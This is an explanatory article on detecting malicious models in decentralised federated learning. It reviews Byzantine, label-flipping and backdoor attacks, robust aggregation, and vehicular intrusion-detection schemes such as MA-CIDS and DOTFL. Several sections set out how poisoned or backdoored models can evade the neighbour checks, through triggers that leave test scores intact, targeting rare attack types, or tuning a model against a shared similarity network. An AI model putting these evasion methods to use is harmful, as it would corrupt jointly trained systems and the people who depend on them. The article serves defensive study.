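# Detecting malicious models in collaborative federated learning by evaluating neighbours' models before aggregation

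## How nodes train together without a server, and what one bad model can do

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners' devices. Phones, vehicles or hospitals each train a copy of the model on their own data, then share the trained copy. Usually a central server collects the copies and combines them, a step called aggregation. In decentralised federated learning there is no server, so each participant, or node, exchanges models directly with a few others, its neighbours, and aggregates them itself. A node cannot see how a neighbour produced its model, and the neighbour may have trained on falsified data or made up the numbers in the model. Researchers have therefore designed neighbour checks, which are tests that a node runs on a received model before deciding whether to merge it and how much weight to give it.

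### From a server to neighbours

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos and typed text on people's phones, which are good training data but often private. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging, works in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters (1,663,370 of them in one digit-reading network the group tested). Each device adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, a series of small steps meant to reduce the model's error on local examples, and sends back the result. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and uses the average as the starting model for the next round.

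Sending everything through a server can slow training or stop it. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) uses vehicles as its example. Cars collect rich training data and have increasing computing power, but they move around, their links to a distant server have delays and limited bandwidth, and a server failure stops training for all of them. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines the communication load. A server has to communicate with every machine in each round, whereas a node in a decentralised network communicates only with its neighbours. On slow networks, the paper's decentralised algorithm ran up to ten times faster than well-optimised server-based ones.

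One round of decentralised training, with a neighbour check in place, goes like this:

1. Each node trains its current model for some steps on its own data.
2. It sends the result to its neighbours.
3. It receives their models.
4. It checks each received model.
5. It merges the models that pass with its own, and starts the next round from the merged model.

Plain decentralised learning skips step 4 and merges everything, by a weighted average over the node and its neighbours:

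xᵢ′ = Wᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is node i's model after local training, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and xᵢ′ is the merged model. The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how much node j can affect node i, and each node's weights add up to 1. With k neighbours and equal weights, every weight is 1/(k + 1). The formula applies to each parameter separately, so the first parameter of the merged model is the weighted average of the first parameters of node i's model and its neighbours' models.

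Averaging models' parameters works only if the models were trained from the same starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 examples and then averaged each pair. The average made a much smaller error on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same random parameters. It performed badly when they had started from different ones, because a given parameter need not play the same role in both networks. Federated Averaging avoids this problem by starting every device in a round from one shared model.

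Instead of averaging the models' parameters, a node can keep the models separate and combine their predictions by vote. Each model classifies the input independently, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. The models don't need a common starting point or the same structure, but the node has to store and run all of them. A bad model with extreme parameters can shift an average by any amount, but in an unweighted ensemble it has only one vote, which changes the outcome only when the other models are closely divided.

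### Why a plain average fails

In a model with a single parameter, a node might hold the value 1.0 and its three neighbours 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The average of all four is 1.0. If the neighbour with 1.0 adds 40 and sends 41, the average jumps to 11. The node moves by a quarter of whatever one neighbour adds, and the neighbour can add any amount. An attacker who knows the other three values can choose the exact result. Those values sum to 3, so to bring the average to 7, the attacker sends 4 × 7 − 3 = 25.

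Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that for any number of parameters and any fixed non-zero weights, a single bad participant can force the weighted average to equal any model it chooses. Reducing the attacker's weight doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send larger numbers to compensate. By this result, a weighted average is safe only if the attacker's weight is zero, which requires identifying the attacker.

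A value of 41 among values near 1 is easy to spot, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a few bad machines can also do significant damage with moderate values, which are hard to detect. They call such machines Byzantine, the standard term for nodes that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term covers both crashed hardware and sabotage, so a defence that tolerates Byzantine nodes has to cope with sabotage, the worse of the two.

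A malicious node can also harm nodes it has no direct link to. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that under plain averaging, one malicious node can add any change it likes to the model of a node several links away. The honest nodes in between pass the change along, one link per round. Each one dilutes the change by averaging, so the attacker enlarges it in advance to compensate. Suppose each node has three neighbours and the victim is two links away. The attacker adds sixteen times the shift it wants, the node in between moves by four times that shift, and a round later the victim moves by the shift itself. A node's safety therefore depends on its neighbours' checks as well as its own, because the effect of a bad model that a neighbour accepts can reach the node through that neighbour's model.

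### What attackers send, and what they want

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, classify attacks by where the corruption enters. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and then trains on them, while in model poisoning it alters the transmitted parameters directly.

The most common form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels some examples, such as marking every stop sign as a speed limit, and the model learns the wrong labels during normal training. Another variant leaves the labels correct and alters the examples imperceptibly. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rate this variant as harder to notice but unfeasible when participants hold different kinds of data.

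Model poisoning gives the attacker more options, such as adding random noise to the parameters, reversing all their signs, or scaling up an otherwise ordinary change until it dominates the average. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *PoCQ* that noise and sign reversal call for different tests. Noise makes a model's changes larger, while sign reversal flips their direction without changing their size, so a test of size alone misses it. More careful attackers first observe what honest participants send, then place their own model just inside the range that a defence accepts. Abed and colleagues note that such attacks require a view of the whole round, which a decentralised system need not give to anyone.

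Attacks differ in purpose as well as method. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse on all tasks or to prevent training from converging. Targeted misclassification degrades performance on one task, such as recognising a single class, and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is narrower still, because the model behaves normally until the input contains a chosen trigger, then gives the answer the attacker picked.

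*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger is by default a small square in the bottom right corner of the image. Each attacker adds the square to some of its own training images, changes their labels to the target class, and then trains its model. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the target class, excluding images that already belong to that class or that the model gets wrong without the trigger. With one attacker among 16 nodes training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the attack success rate averaged more than 60% on honest nodes' models and ended above 80% on those of the attacker's direct neighbours.

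A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean images high, so a node that tests a received model on its own clean images may find nothing wrong. To address this, Biswas and colleagues have nodes reconstruct possible triggers and compare them with their neighbours' reconstructions.

### Honest nodes that look suspicious

Honest models often differ from one another, though everything so far assumes they are similar. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every node's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and non-IID when nodes hold different kinds or proportions of examples. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as the normal condition of federated learning, since the data on a phone depend on who uses it. Similarly, a car driven in the mountains will record different data from one driven in a port city.

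Experimenters usually start from a standard dataset and deliberately split it unevenly. The common tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a way of drawing random shares that add up to one, with a parameter α that controls how even the shares are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to draw a mix of classes for each of 100 participants, who then received 500 CIFAR-10 images each. Participants all get the same mix as α approaches infinity, and each gets a single class as α approaches zero. In the most skewed setting, plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place. There was no attacker, so an undefended average is fragile even among honest participants. Changing how the server applies the updates raised the 30.1% to 76.9%, so much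 of the loss was avoidable.

The same α can produce different splits in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the ten classes, whereas other experimenters draw, for each class, the shares that go to the different participants and apply α in full to each share, which gives a noticeably milder split. Under that second scheme, *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) shows participants with only two or three classes each at α = 0.05 and a fairly balanced mix at α = 5. Biswas and colleagues run their CIFAR-10 tests at 0.25, 0.5 and infinity, which is the IID case. Nodes can also differ in more than class proportions. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, they differ in handwriting.

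Non-IID data cause a neighbour check to falsely reject honest nodes' models. A node that has seen mostly trucks trains a model biased towards trucks, which can look like an attack to a neighbour that has seen few. Guo and colleagues, whose experiments use IID data, acknowledge that with non-IID data a node has trouble telling a malicious neighbour from an honest one with different data.

### Sturdier averages

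One response to the weakness of the average is to replace it with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot drag far. Three such rules turn up again and again as baselines in experiments on neighbour checks:

- Krum picks the one model with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest fellows, where n is the number of models and f the number of bad ones the designer expects.
- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter, the middle one of the received values.
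- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops, for each parameter, a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

In the example with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 41, the plain average was 11. The median is 1.05, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping the lowest and highest values.

These rules were designed for systems with a server and are poorly suited to small neighbourhoods. Blanchard and colleagues prove Krum's guarantee only when n is greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating even one attacker requires at least five models. A node with three neighbours has four, counting its own. The proof also assumes that the honest contributions are IID. Abed and colleagues add that Krum and the trimmed mean require knowing the number of attackers, and that all three rules require one party to hold every model in the round. Experimenters get around the last requirement by running the rule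 separately at each node, on whatever its neighbours have sent.

How well that works depends on where the attackers are in the network. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained digit classifiers on a simulated network of 128 nodes, using a crude attack in which malicious nodes sent random numbers in place of a model. Krum gave 95% accuracy with no attackers and 87% when 30% of the nodes, chosen at random, were malicious. In a network where a few hubs hold many of the links, making the best-connected 25% of the nodes malicious cut accuracy to 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A related rule, the geometric median, which looks for the point with the least total distance to the received models, did little better at 15%.

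Abed and colleagues also distinguish aggregation rules, such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, from detectors. These rules limit the influence of an odd model within one round but produce no lasting judgement about the node that sent it, so the same node can try again in the next round without its earlier model counting against it.

### The three choices in a neighbour check

A neighbour check evaluates individual models. Its designer has to decide what to measure, what to compare the measurement with, and what to do about a bad result.

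In a behavioural check, the node runs the received model on some data and scores the predictions. This exposes a model that predicts badly even if its parameters look ordinary, but it takes computing time and requires suitable labelled examples. A parameter check takes little computing time because it compares the size of the parameters, their direction or their distance from some reference without running the model. Guo and colleagues point out that two models can have parameters that are close together and still perform very differently, a weakness that sophisticated attacks exploit. Their own defence, UBAR, uses distance to shortlist models and then tests those models on data.

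Both kinds of measurement need a reference. A node always has its own local data, but these reflect only its own experience, and nobody else can verify a verdict based on them. Abed and colleagues describe a system that gives every node the same public test set, so that anyone can repeat the test, but they object that hospitals could hardly assemble one when patient records may not leave the hospital. A node can instead use its own model as the reference. Guo and colleagues favour this because neighbours cannot manipulate that model, whereas they can manipulate the average or median of what they send. This protection holds within a round but weakens over many rounds, because a node's own model contains whatever it merged earlier. The remaining option is to compare neighbours' models with one another, which requires no test data but fails when colluding attackers make up most of a neighbourhood.

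When a model fails the test, the mildest response is to merge it with a reduced weight. Blanchard and colleagues' proof implies that a fixed reduction gives no protection against an attacker who can send arbitrarily large numbers, so the node has to reduce the weight further for more unusual models or also cap the size of the numbers. Rejecting the model for that round is safer, and if the sender was honest, training loses only one contribution. Excluding the sender for good stops a persistent attacker, but if the sender was honest, training permanently loses its data. Abed and colleagues therefore reserve permanent removal for misconduct that can be proved from the published record. For statistical oddities, they suspend the sender for a limited time, because honest nodes with unusual data also produce them.

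## Vehicles that test each other's intrusion detectors: MA-CIDS

Vehicles on the same road can form a vehicular ad hoc network (VANET), in which they send each other their positions, speeds and hazard warnings by radio. A compromised vehicle can use the network to spread false reports or flood its neighbours with traffic. To defend against this, vehicles can use an intrusion detector, a classifier that labels network activity as normal or as an attack. A single vehicle meets only some kinds of attack, so it can benefit from detectors that other vehicles have trained. Ghaleb, Saeed and colleagues (2020) designed MA-CIDS to share detectors in this way, and describe it in *Misbehavior-Aware On-Demand Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Distributed Ensemble Learning for VANET*. A vehicle that receives a detector tests it on its own data, discards it if the score is unusually low, and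 otherwise gives it a weighted vote.

### Training a detector and asking for others

Each vehicle collects data on its own network activity and that of its neighbours. It removes incomplete records, converts categories to numbers, rescales the features and keeps those that a chi-square test links most closely to the labels. It then trains a random forest on 60% of the examples. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the examples, that classify by vote. The vehicle uses the remaining 40% to test its own forest and later its neighbours' forests. Training and testing both need correct labels, and Ghaleb and colleagues don't explain how a moving vehicle would obtain them.

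The vehicle computes three scores. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

A vehicle asks for help when it has few collaborators and its detection F1 has fallen below a threshold. It broadcasts a request, and each neighbour in direct radio range decides whether to send its forest, together with the precision and recall it measured at home. Neighbours log the requests and refuse a vehicle that asks too often. (The printed algorithm also requires that *less* than a set time has passed since the last approved request. A limit on repeat requests would need the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

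Vehicles share forests on demand to save bandwidth. A vehicle sends its forest once, whereas it would have to keep sending verdicts. Sharing on demand does little for security, because malicious vehicles receive the same broadcast and can answer it.

### What a neighbour's own figures are worth

The receiver runs each forest i on its test set and calculates two weights:

pᵢ = claimed precisionᵢ × tested precisionᵢ

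rᵢ = claimed recallᵢ × tested recallᵢ

The sender supplies the claimed figures, which the receiver checks by testing the model itself. Ghaleb and colleagues describe the tested figure as a penalty on the claim. A forest with a claimed recall of 0.95 and a tested recall of 0.60 gets a recall weight of 0.57.

Each sender chooses what recall to claim. Suppose two forests both have a tested recall of 0.90. An honest sender reports the 0.95 it measured at home and gets a weight of 0.855, while a liar claims 1.0 and gets 0.90. Since recall can't exceed 1, a valid claim can never raise a weight above the tested recall, and it lowers the weight of any sender that admits to errors. If the receiver ignored the claims, both senders would get 0.90. The claims therefore add no protection and give dishonest vehicles a small advantage. The printed algorithm also has no step that rejects an impossible claim,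 such as a recall of 50, though any sensible implementation would need one.

A receiver could instead treat a large gap between a vehicle's claimed and tested performance as a sign of lying. In their discussion, Ghaleb and colleagues write that the system excludes classifiers with such a gap, but their algorithm excludes forests on tested F1 alone. Even if the algorithm checked for the gap, an attacker could estimate how its forest would score and claim that number. An honest vehicle could also fail the check if the receiver's traffic differs from its own.

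### How the votes combine

When new activity needs classifying, every forest in the ensemble votes, including the vehicle's own. Write dᵢ = 1 if forest i votes "intruder" and dᵢ = 0 if it votes "normal". The ensemble's verdict is "normal" if

Σ pᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σ pᵢ > Σ rᵢdᵢ / Σ rᵢ

and "intruder" otherwise, so a tie raises the alarm. The left side is the share of all precision weight held by the forests voting "normal". The right side is the share of all recall weight held by those voting "intruder".

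At first sight an attacker could exploit this split. A forest that misses half of all attacks but rarely raises a false alarm might have a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.98. Its "normal" votes are the harmful ones, and the formula appears to give them a weight of 0.98. Dividing by the totals prevents this. Let P and R stand for the summed precision and recall weights of each camp. Multiplying out the inequality turns it into

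P(normal) × R(normal) > P(intruder) × R(intruder)

so both weights count for both camps. In a bloc of identical forests, each one has an effective weight of √(p × r). For the forest in the example, with a claim of 1.0 for both figures, that is √(0.98 × 0.50) = 0.70. An honest forest that claims 0.95 and tests at 0.95 has a weight of about 0.90.

The penalty is modest. On traffic that is half attacks, a malicious vehicle's random forest that guesses at random has a precision and recall of about 0.5, so it still carries more than half the weight of a good one. The weight approaches zero only when precision or recall does, as with a forest that labels nearly everything as normal and so catches almost no attacks.

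### Excluding the worst forests with a box plot

Before voting, the receiver removes forests whose tested F1 is far below the rest, using the box-plot rule for outliers. A quarter of the scores lie below the first quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the third quartile, Q3. The interquartile range, IQR, is Q3 − Q1. The usual rule treats any score below Q1 − 1.5 IQR as a low outlier, but the paper's algorithm sets the cutoff at Q3 − 1.5 IQR. The accompanying text describes an ordinary box plot, so the formula may be a misprint, and it is unclear from the published results which version the group ran.

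The choice of limit can determine whether an honest vehicle's forest is removed. Suppose a vehicle has tested eight forests and found F1 scores of 0.55, 0.84, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The forest scoring 0.55 comes from an attacker, and the one scoring 0.84 from an honest vehicle with little data. Taking the quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves, Q1 is 0.88, Q3 is 0.955 and the IQR is 0.075. The usual limit is 0.88 − 0.1125 = 0.7675, which removes only the attacker's forest. The printed limit is 0.955 − 0.1125 = 0.8425, which also removes the honest vehicle's. The table adds two cases with more attackers, all scoring below 0.60.

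| Tested F1 scores | Usual limit (Q1 − 1.5 IQR) | Printed limit (Q3 − 1.5 IQR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.84, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.7675: removes the attacker | 0.8425: removes the attacker and one honest forest |
| 0.55, 0.56, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.4175: removes nothing | 0.6325: removes both attackers |
| 0.55, 0.56, 0.57, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | −0.02: removes nothing | 0.37: removes nothing |

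With two attackers, their scores pull Q1 down and widen the IQR, so the usual limit falls below both scores and rejects neither attacker. The printed limit still rejects both, but it also rejects more honest forests. If honest scores followed a bell curve, the printed limit would exclude about 9% of honest forests even with no attacker present, compared with 0.35% for the usual limit.

Neither version works with three attackers out of eight. Because Q3 equals Q1 + IQR, the printed limit equals Q1 − 0.5 IQR. Both limits are therefore below Q1 whenever the scores vary, so neither can remove a forest that scores Q1 or better. Once attackers with similar scores make up more than a quarter of the forests, Q1 is one of their scores, and neither limit removes them.

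This weakness exists because the limit depends on how the neighbours' scores compare with each other, so attackers can lower it if there are enough of them. The F1 scores themselves are hard to manipulate, because the receiver measures them itself on its own data. A limit set at a fixed margin below the receiver's own F1 would not change with the number of attackers.

Ghaleb and colleagues acknowledge that the limit falls as intruders increase, and that intruders then stay in the ensemble, but they argue that the harm is small because low scores mean low weights. We can check this with the third row of the table, assuming that each forest's precision and recall equal its F1, and that the honest vehicles claim their true scores while the attackers claim 1.0. The three attackers then hold 27% of the total weight, compared with 37.5% of the votes in an unweighted ensemble. If all five honest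 forests agree, they win under either scheme. If one of them wrongly sides with the attackers, the other four still win the weighted vote, but an unweighted vote is tied at four each. If two do, the attackers win under either scheme.

If honest forests each erred 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two or more would err together in only about 2% of cases. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because forests trained on similar traffic tend to miss the same unfamiliar attacks. The reply is therefore sound for ordinary traffic but weaker for the rare attacks where a vehicle most needs help.

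*WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), a later system, avoids the falling limit by keeping a fixed number of models, T. A trusted server scores each participant's intrusion detector by F1 on validation data. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible bell-like curve, to the scores, works out how far along the curve each score lies, and keeps the T models that lie furthest along. A higher F1 always lies further along the curve, so this selects the same models as keeping the T highest F1 scores without fitting a curve.

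A fixed quota doesn't loosen as the number of attackers grows, but it discards the same number of models even when everyone is honest, and someone has to choose T without knowing how many attackers there are. Sameera and colleagues assume that at most a third of participants are malicious, and they test with three out of twenty (15%). They report that their method improves the combined model's F1 by 1% to 14% over other defences. The server's validation data consist only of examples that a model already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, which leaves out the borderline cases where a subtle attack might show. Without a server, vehicles would also have to supply their own validation data.

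### The experiment

Ghaleb and colleagues tested MA-CIDS by simulating vehicles on a two-lane road 5 km long, with speeds of up to 80 km/h and densities from 10 to 50 vehicles per kilometre. Each vehicle could reach others up to 1,000 m away. Away from the ends of the road, a vehicle therefore had about 20 others in range at the lowest density and 100 at the highest, far more than the handful of neighbours in many decentralised networks.

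The simulator supplied only the vehicles' movement, so the group took network traffic from NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion-detection dataset, and gave each vehicle a small chunk of it. They made 10% of the vehicles share misleading classifiers. They compared MA-CIDS with a conventional ensemble that gives every classifier an equal vote without checking any of them. Besides random forests, they tried gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes.

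| Classifier type | F1: MA-CIDS / equal votes | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.97 / 0.93 | 4% / 11% | 2% / 5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 / 0.93 | 4% / 8% | 5% / 7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 / 0.89 | 11% / 29% | 0% / 0% |

The false positive rate is the share of normal traffic that sets off an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that go unnoticed. MA-CIDS had the higher F1 with all three types of classifier, and random forests gave the best result. The main gain was in false alarms, which fell from 11% of normal traffic to 4% with random forests.

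A few of the published numbers conflict. The false positive rate for equally weighted support vector machines is given in the text as 23%, not 29%. For support vector machines in MA-CIDS, the paper lists both a recall of 0.90 and a false negative rate of zero, but a false negative rate of zero would mean a recall of 1.00. These discrepancies don't affect the random-forest comparison.

In a second set of runs, the group raised the share of misbehaving vehicles from 10% to 40%. Performance fell as the share rose, but it fell less with more collaborators. With 50 collaborators, F1 fell only from 99% to 98%. However, the paper's description of the runs lists only 10, 20, 30 and 40 collaborators.

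The time needed to build the ensemble also rose steeply as denser traffic brought more collaborators. Ghaleb and colleagues suggest that a vehicle in dense traffic can limit itself to some of its neighbours, since detection hardly improves beyond a certain number. This could be risky, because in their second set of runs misbehaving vehicles harmed the smaller ensembles most.

### How much the check contributes

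MA-CIDS both excludes low scorers and weights the remaining votes, but the group doesn't test either measure alone. Weighting could improve an ensemble even without attackers, by giving less weight to forests that honest vehicles trained on poor data. The results table has no attack-free run of the equal vote, so some of the rise from 0.93 to 0.97 may not come from catching malicious vehicles.

The runs with 40% misbehaving vehicles have the same problem. If the bad forests had similar scores, the box-plot rule could not have removed them when they made up that much of the group. The vote must then have kept F1 at 98%, which it could do even with equal weights, because 30 honest forests that agree with one another will outvote 20 bad ones.

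In a later experiment, a plain vote was enough to withstand one malicious participant. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, had three participants each train 100 decision trees on data from CICIDS2017, another intrusion dataset, with a different mix of attack types for each participant. A server pooled the 300 trees and let them vote, without any check or weighting. One participant reversed the labels of a random 20%, 40% or 60% of its training examples. The pooled forest's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96% because the 200 honest trees outvoted the attacker's 100.

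This appears to contradict the poor performance of equal votes in the MA-CIDS experiment, where only 10% of vehicles misbehaved. The quality of the honest models may explain the difference. In the BRFID experiment, each honest participant was about 99.9% accurate, so their trees nearly always agreed. Forests trained on small chunks of NSL-KDD probably disagree more often, so bad votes can swing more decisions. If so, a check is most useful when honest models are mediocre, but that is also when they are hardest to tell from malicious ones.

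Muallem and colleagues also measured how the attacker's own trees performed on held-out data, which is close to the test a vehicle runs in MA-CIDS. The trees' accuracy was 99.96% with no reversed labels, 99.82% with 20% reversed, 97.65% with 40% and 84.33% with 60%. A test score would expose heavy label flipping, but the drop at 20% is only 0.14 percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary differences between vehicles. Missing the light poisoning matters little in this case because it did little damage. The figures come from a single run, and the 84.33% is surprisingly high, since trees trained on mostly reversed labels should misclassify most traffic.

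### Testing on real vehicle data

NSL-KDD contains general computer-network traffic. Its attacks include password guessing, port scans, buffer overflows and abuse of mail and file-transfer programs. None of them involves a vehicle reporting a false position or a nonexistent traffic jam. The simulated road determined which vehicles could communicate with each other, but the detectors never classified vehicle messages.

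Cutting one dataset into chunks also makes a neighbour check easier. If the chunks resemble each other, a forest trained on one chunk will do well on another vehicle's test set, so the scores of honest vehicles' forests will cluster tightly and a bad forest will stand out. *SoK* (Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 60 publications on federated intrusion detection in vehicles, lists artificial IID splits, trivial benchmarks and weak adversarial evaluation among the field's recurring faults.

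Data from individual vehicles are much less tidy. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of simulated safety messages in which some vehicles flood the network. Ninety-four vehicles had their own data, with test sets of 3 to 114 messages and an average of 36. Before any sharing, the vehicles' neural networks were 47% to 79% accurate on their own test data, with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

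These numbers would cause MA-CIDS two problems. First, small test sets make scores noisy. For a detector that is right 68% of the time, a test on 36 messages has a standard error of about 8 points, and a vehicle with three test messages can only record an accuracy of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Second, scores vary widely among honest vehicles. If a receiver found the same mean and standard deviation among its neighbours' scores, and they followed a bell curve, the usual box-plot limit would be about 48%, so a detector that guessed at random between two classes would usually pass. This is only a rough guide, since MA-CIDS uses F1 and tests each model on the receiver's data rather than the sender's, but a wide spread has the same effect.

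The precision, recall and false-alarm figures in the MA-CIDS experiment imply that roughly half the test traffic was attacks. If only 1% of the traffic on a real road were malicious, only about one in five of the same detector's alarms would be correct, given its 4% false positive rate and 2% false negative rate. A vehicle would also have few attacks in its test set, so its estimate of a neighbour's recall, one of the two figures behind each vote, could be based on only a handful of examples.

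### Attacks that leave the score intact

Ghaleb and colleagues don't specify how they made the misleading classifiers, for example by flipping labels or training on the wrong data. They also don't include an attacker who knows about the test and prepares for it. They conclude that the system is well protected against colluding vehicles, but the experiments support only the narrower claim that it copes with forests that score badly on the test.

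A backdoor is one way to avoid a bad score. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, planted one in a single vehicle's neural network, again using safety messages. In a tenth of the training messages, they set the reported position to a fixed point, which served as the trigger, and relabelled those messages as benign. The network then classified 94% of malicious messages with the trigger as benign. It missed 26% of malicious messages without the trigger, compared with 27% before the attack, and its false alarm rate rose only from 15% to 16%. A neighbour testing this network on messages without the trigger would have had no reason to reject it or reduce its weight.

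An attacker can also train a forest to miss one rare type of attack, without using a trigger. If that type makes up 1% of the attacks in the receiver's test set, missing all of it lowers recall by about one percentage point and F1 by about half a point, so the forest passes the box-plot rule and keeps almost its full weight. It still has only one vote, but many honest forests may not have been trained on the rare attack and would also classify it as normal, so a few malicious votes could be enough to let it through.

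## Vehicles that compare received neural networks: DOTFL and DEFEND

MA-CIDS runs each received model on local data, so every vehicle needs correctly labelled examples. Two later systems, DOTFL and DEFEND, inspect the parameters of neural networks instead. In DOTFL, vehicles estimate how far apart the received networks are and discard any that resemble no other. DEFEND uses a trusted server to examine the small part of each network that one particular attack changes most.

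### Measuring distance by optimal transport

Pacheco, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Aggregation Approach for Vehicular Federated Learning*, wanted vehicles to merge only models trained on similar data. They measured similarity using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with the least work, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. If we picture two distributions as heaps of earth, the earth mover's distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other.

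Suppose three vehicles photograph roads graded 1 (smooth), 2 or 3 (very rough). Half of vehicle A's images are grade 1 and half are grade 2, written (0.5, 0.5, 0). Vehicle B has (0.5, 0, 0.5) and vehicle C has (0, 0.5, 0.5). Turning A's distribution into B's means moving 0.5 by one grade, a distance of 0.5. Turning it into C's means moving 0.5 by two grades, a distance of 1. If we measured only overlap, B and C would be equally far from A, because each overlaps with half of A's distribution.

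In general, the distance between distributions ψ and ν is

φ(ψ, ν) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

where γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from position i to position j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The amounts can't be negative, and they must add up to ψ over the starting positions and to ν over the destinations. The result depends on the choice of d. The difference |i − j| suits grades of roughness but not unordered classes. CIFAR-10 numbers cars 1 and trucks 9, so |i − j| would treat them as near opposites. Pacheco and colleagues write that any distance will do and don't specify which one they used for their images.

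Vehicles keep their data private, so they can't calculate this distance directly. Instead, an edge server, a computer attached to a base station, builds sample datasets, trains a network on each and calculates the distances between the datasets. It then trains another network, NSIM, to predict those distances from the trained networks' parameters alone. Every vehicle gets a copy of NSIM and has to trust the server that trained it.

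As described, NSIM learns only from honestly trained networks, so a sabotaged network is unlike anything in its training data. Pacheco and colleagues expect NSIM to rate malicious models as far from all others, but its training does not guarantee this. Malicious vehicles also receive a copy of NSIM, so they can adjust a model until NSIM rates it as ordinary.

### How DOTFL merges models

Each vehicle keeps a limited store of recent models, its own and other vehicles'. When two vehicles meet, DOTFL works as follows:

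1. They exchange lists of hashes, short fingerprints that identify the models each one holds.
2. Each predicts the other's movement and estimates how much data it can send before the link breaks.
3. They compress and send the models that the other lacks, leaving some out if time is short.
4. Each vehicle uses NSIM to estimate the distance between every pair of models in its store.
5. A clustering algorithm groups models that are close together, and the vehicle discards any model that joins no group.
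6. The vehicle merges the models in its own group, giving newer ones more weight.

In a variant of step 6, the vehicle merges models from all groups, with less weight for more distant ones. Two colluding attackers who send nearly identical models form their own group, so step 5 keeps both models. These models would influence the result under the variant, but not if the vehicle merged only its own group. An honest vehicle with unusual data, however, may have its model discarded because it fits no group.

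### The accuracy gain and the attackers that got through

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 10 to 100 vehicles in a 2 km by 2 km area, using traffic traces from Cologne for their movements. The vehicles classified images from standard datasets: CIFAR-10, the more detailed CIFAR-100, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the main experiments, 30% of the vehicles were malicious and sent "incorrect weights". The group doesn't describe how it generated those weights, so it is unclear whether they were random noise or something subtler.

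DOTFL was compared with Federated Averaging, SCAFFOLD and a method the table calls direct exchange. The first two use a server, and SCAFFOLD also corrects for differences between participants' data. In direct exchange, vehicles merge whatever their neighbours send.

| Dataset and number of vehicles | DOTFL | Direct exchange | Federated Averaging | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 89.2% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
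| CIFAR-100, 10 | 63.2% | 57.8% | 54.6% | 56.1% |
| MNIST, 10 | 99.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 87.0% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 61.0% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| MNIST, 100 | 97.2% | 93.3% | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The group reports an accuracy gain of up to 22%, but the largest gains in its published accuracies are 9.6 percentage points in absolute terms and 16% in relative terms. None of the competing methods is designed to detect malicious models, so the comparison doesn't show how DOTFL would compare with Krum or the median. With 100 vehicles, SCAFFOLD beat DOTFL on two of the three datasets without checking any models.

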